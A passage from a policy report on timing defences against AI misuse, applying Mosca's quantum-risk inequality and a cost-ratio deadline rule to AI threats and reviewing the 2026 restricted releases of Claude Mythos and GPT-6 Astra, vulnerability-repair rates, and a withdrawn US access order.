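### Two rules for when to start

Quantum computing poses a similar timing problem. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects data today, and nobody knows when one will exist. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed that an organisation should worry if

*x* + *y* > *z*

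where *x* is how many years its data must stay secret, *y* is how many years it needs to switch to new encryption, and *z* is how many years remain until such a computer exists. The first term matters because a spy can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. If an organisation's records must stay secret for ten years and the switch takes five, it is already late unless the computer is at least 15 years away.

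For AI, *y* becomes the time it takes to put defences in place and *z* the time until the threat date. The other term usually drops out, because an attacker who gets a better tool next year can't use it to break into a network as it was last year. There is then reason to worry if *y* is longer than *z*.

But *x* matters again for equipment that nobody can update. Suppose a manufacturer needs two years to redesign the controller for a water pump, each controller stays in use for ten years, and the threat date is five years away. The manufacturer sells the last unsafe controller in year two, and it runs until year 12, seven years after attackers become able to exploit it. Open-weight models pose a similar problem because they stay in circulation for years. Their developers have to consider whether better retraining methods could make them dangerous long after release.

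Planning for quantum computers differs from planning for AI misuse in two other ways. Engineers already have standard replacements for the vulnerable encryption, so *y* is mostly the time it takes to install them, whereas researchers still have to invent some defences against new pathogens. An organisation preparing for quantum computers also has little influence over *z*, while an AI company can sometimes delay the threat date by withholding a model.

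Mosca's rule needs a value for *z*, and forecasters can offer only a range. The next rule is this report's own illustration of how to choose a deadline from a range. Suppose that each year in which the defences are late costs *b* in expected harm, and each year in which they are early costs *a* in money and lost benefits. Let *F* be the probability that the threat date has arrived by a given deadline. Moving the deadline back by a year costs about *b* if the threat has already arrived and saves about *a* if it hasn't. The two balance when *bF* = *a*(1 − *F*), so the best deadline is the date at which

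*F* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

For example, suppose a planner thinks the threat date is equally likely to fall at any time in the ten years from January 2027.

| Cost of a late year compared with an early one | Probability that the threat has arrived by the deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 per cent | January 2032 |
| 3 times as high | 25 per cent | Mid-2029 |
| 9 times as high | 10 per cent | January 2028 |
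| 99 times as high | 1 per cent | February 2027 |

A planner who prepares for the median date is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that being late is no worse than being early. The defences also have to be finished by the deadline. If they take two years and being late is nine times as bad as being early, the planner should have started in January 2026, and now has to look for partial measures that take less time.

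The value of *b* has to allow for the chance that nobody attacks. For instance, Righetti gives two estimates of the annual chance of a lone-wolf epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, 0.15 and 1.0 per cent. The difference between them is at least 85 expected deaths a year, or $850 million if the planner values a life at $10 million. Defences that prevented all of these deaths would reach the 9-to-1 ratio if having them a year early cost about $94 million. The true harm could be far higher, since some epidemics would kill millions, but no real defence would prevent all of it.

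Sarma and colleagues give similar advice without a formula, in a report drafted mostly by language models, then checked and revised by the researchers. They say security planners should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is much worse than building AI testing capacity too soon. This amounts to treating *b* as much larger than *a* and choosing an early percentile.

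People could also abuse this reasoning, because a bad enough possible catastrophe can justify almost any precaution, as the bottom row of the table shows. Some drawbacks of acting early are also hard to see, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or research that nobody begins. Leaving them out makes *a*, the cost of acting a year early, too small. If the true cost is three times the visible cost, a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, and the deadline moves from January 2028 to mid-2029. It therefore makes sense to set different deadlines for different measures. Testing capacity and backup generators should come early because they are fairly cheap and useful in any case, while a ban on releasing models needs stronger evidence that the threat is near.

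The rule also depends on the 10 per cent date, which is the least reliable part of a forecast. Two forecasters who agree on a median of 2032 may give 10 per cent dates that are years apart, and neither has much evidence for their date.

### Ability thresholds as triggers

A planner can avoid some of this guesswork by acting on an observed event rather than a forecast. Sarma and colleagues say that planners should adjust security measures when a model first demonstrates a dangerous ability, whether or not anyone can buy the model yet. They add that practical barriers still determine how much the ability helps an attacker.

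AI companies can apply their safety frameworks without forecasting when a dangerous ability will arrive. A company tests a new model before release and compares the results with levels it has defined in advance, such as OpenAI's "High" level or Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. If the model reaches a level, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company adds safeguards, such as guarding the weights more closely, blocking certain requests or limiting who can use the model.

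These triggers suit measures that take days or weeks, but they come much too late for slower ones. Suppose a national programme to protect hospitals takes two years and starts when a company first finds the dangerous ability in its own model. If open-weight models lag by AISI's figure of four to seven months, attackers could download an equivalent model 17 to 20 months before the programme is finished. Slow defences therefore have to start from a forecast, which may be wrong.

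People may also fail to act when the trigger comes. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as trip wires for a response, because AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, and policy has changed little. People find it hard to define a threshold in advance, and when a model reaches it, they argue about what that means. Sarma and colleagues recommend using the indicators in regular reviews instead. Regular reviews leave room for judgement, but they also make it easier to postpone action, especially for a company that would lose sales by acting. A framework also binds only the company that adopts it, while the threat date may depend on a developer without one.

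### What the restricted releases of 2026 gained

In April 2026, Anthropic began a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls Project Glasswing. In September, OpenAI similarly limited the full cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model to selected testers. If AISI's lag holds for Astra too, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027.

Estimates of how much time Anthropic gained were short from the start. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor called the programme "really necessary" but estimated that open-weight models would catch up in about six months, which would have been early October. AISI's later estimate of the lag implies that they would catch up between August and November.

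By June, some people thought the threat date had already passed. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took that month's warning from the Five Eyes agencies to mean that governments could no longer confine powerful hacking abilities to benign users. SC Media reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had beaten Claude Opus in a comparison by the security firm Semgrep. But Semgrep's technology chief thought no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits yet, so Uren was probably a few months early.

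Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 22, 2026, reported that the company and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. It said that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, report and repair flaws rather than on how fast they could find them.

Repairs were much slower. About five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck counted the entries in Anthropic's ledger of findings. Only 202 findings, or 0.8 per cent, were marked as fixed, which implies a total of around 26,000. Another 2,096 had been reported to the people who maintain the software, without a confirmed repair. At the confirmed rate of about 40 repairs a month, fixing those 2,096 alone would take more than four years. Fixing them in another five months would require working ten times as fast.

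The count probably makes the programme look worse than it was. Maintainers may have repaired some flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and the ledger may not include fixes that partners made in their own products. Some findings could also be harmless or wrong. One repair to software that millions of people use may matter more than a hundred repairs elsewhere.

Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, noted in June that almost nothing had been patched, and said there was "something fishy" about the data, which Anthropic would not release in detail. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, restricting Mythos gained even less time, since attackers could have used other models. The slow repairs are a problem even if Mythos is no better than other models. Aspen Digital also concludes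 that the newest models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair.

In Mosca's terms, *y* was much larger than *z*. The restriction gained some months, but repairs would have taken years at the existing pace. At that pace, keeping Mythos private for one more month would have allowed about 40 more confirmed repairs, whereas doubling the pace would have added about 200 over the same five months. Funding the people who check and repair software would therefore probably have helped more than a longer delay, especially if they fixed the most dangerous flaws first.

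### False alarms and withheld benefits

Restrictions can also do harm when the danger is absent or exaggerated. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

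The order had all the features that Kapoor and Narayanan call extraordinary. It came before any public evidence of harm, it restricted a company and its customers rather than attackers, and the executive branch issued it alone. The government may have had a real concern that Anthropic then dealt with. But for almost three weeks, people who used the models to protect their systems lost access along with everyone else.

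Even better-designed restrictions hinder defenders. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe objects to heavier rules on releases, more safeguards and sending security questions to a weaker model, because he thinks these limit what start-ups and independent researchers can build for defenders. Bernardi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in biology, where removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a terrorist but would also hinder students and scientists who fight disease. The big companies that got Mythos first already had security teams, while a small hospital that could have used the help had to wait.

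Earlier warnings about AI have a mixed record. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* says many people expected disinformation to make openly available language models too dangerous somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which didn't happen as they feared. Fears about image generators did come true, since anyone can now download a model and make fake sexual images of real people.

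Reasonable planners can still raise a few false alarms. Someone who follows the second rule with a 9-to-1 ratio will finish before the threat arrives nine times out of ten, if the forecasts are sound, and will look overcautious each time. The harm from acting early depends on the precaution. If planners buy masks three years too soon, most will still be available when an epidemic starts, though some may have expired. Banning a useful model three years too soon withholds it for that time, and companies may resist the next ban even if the danger is real.
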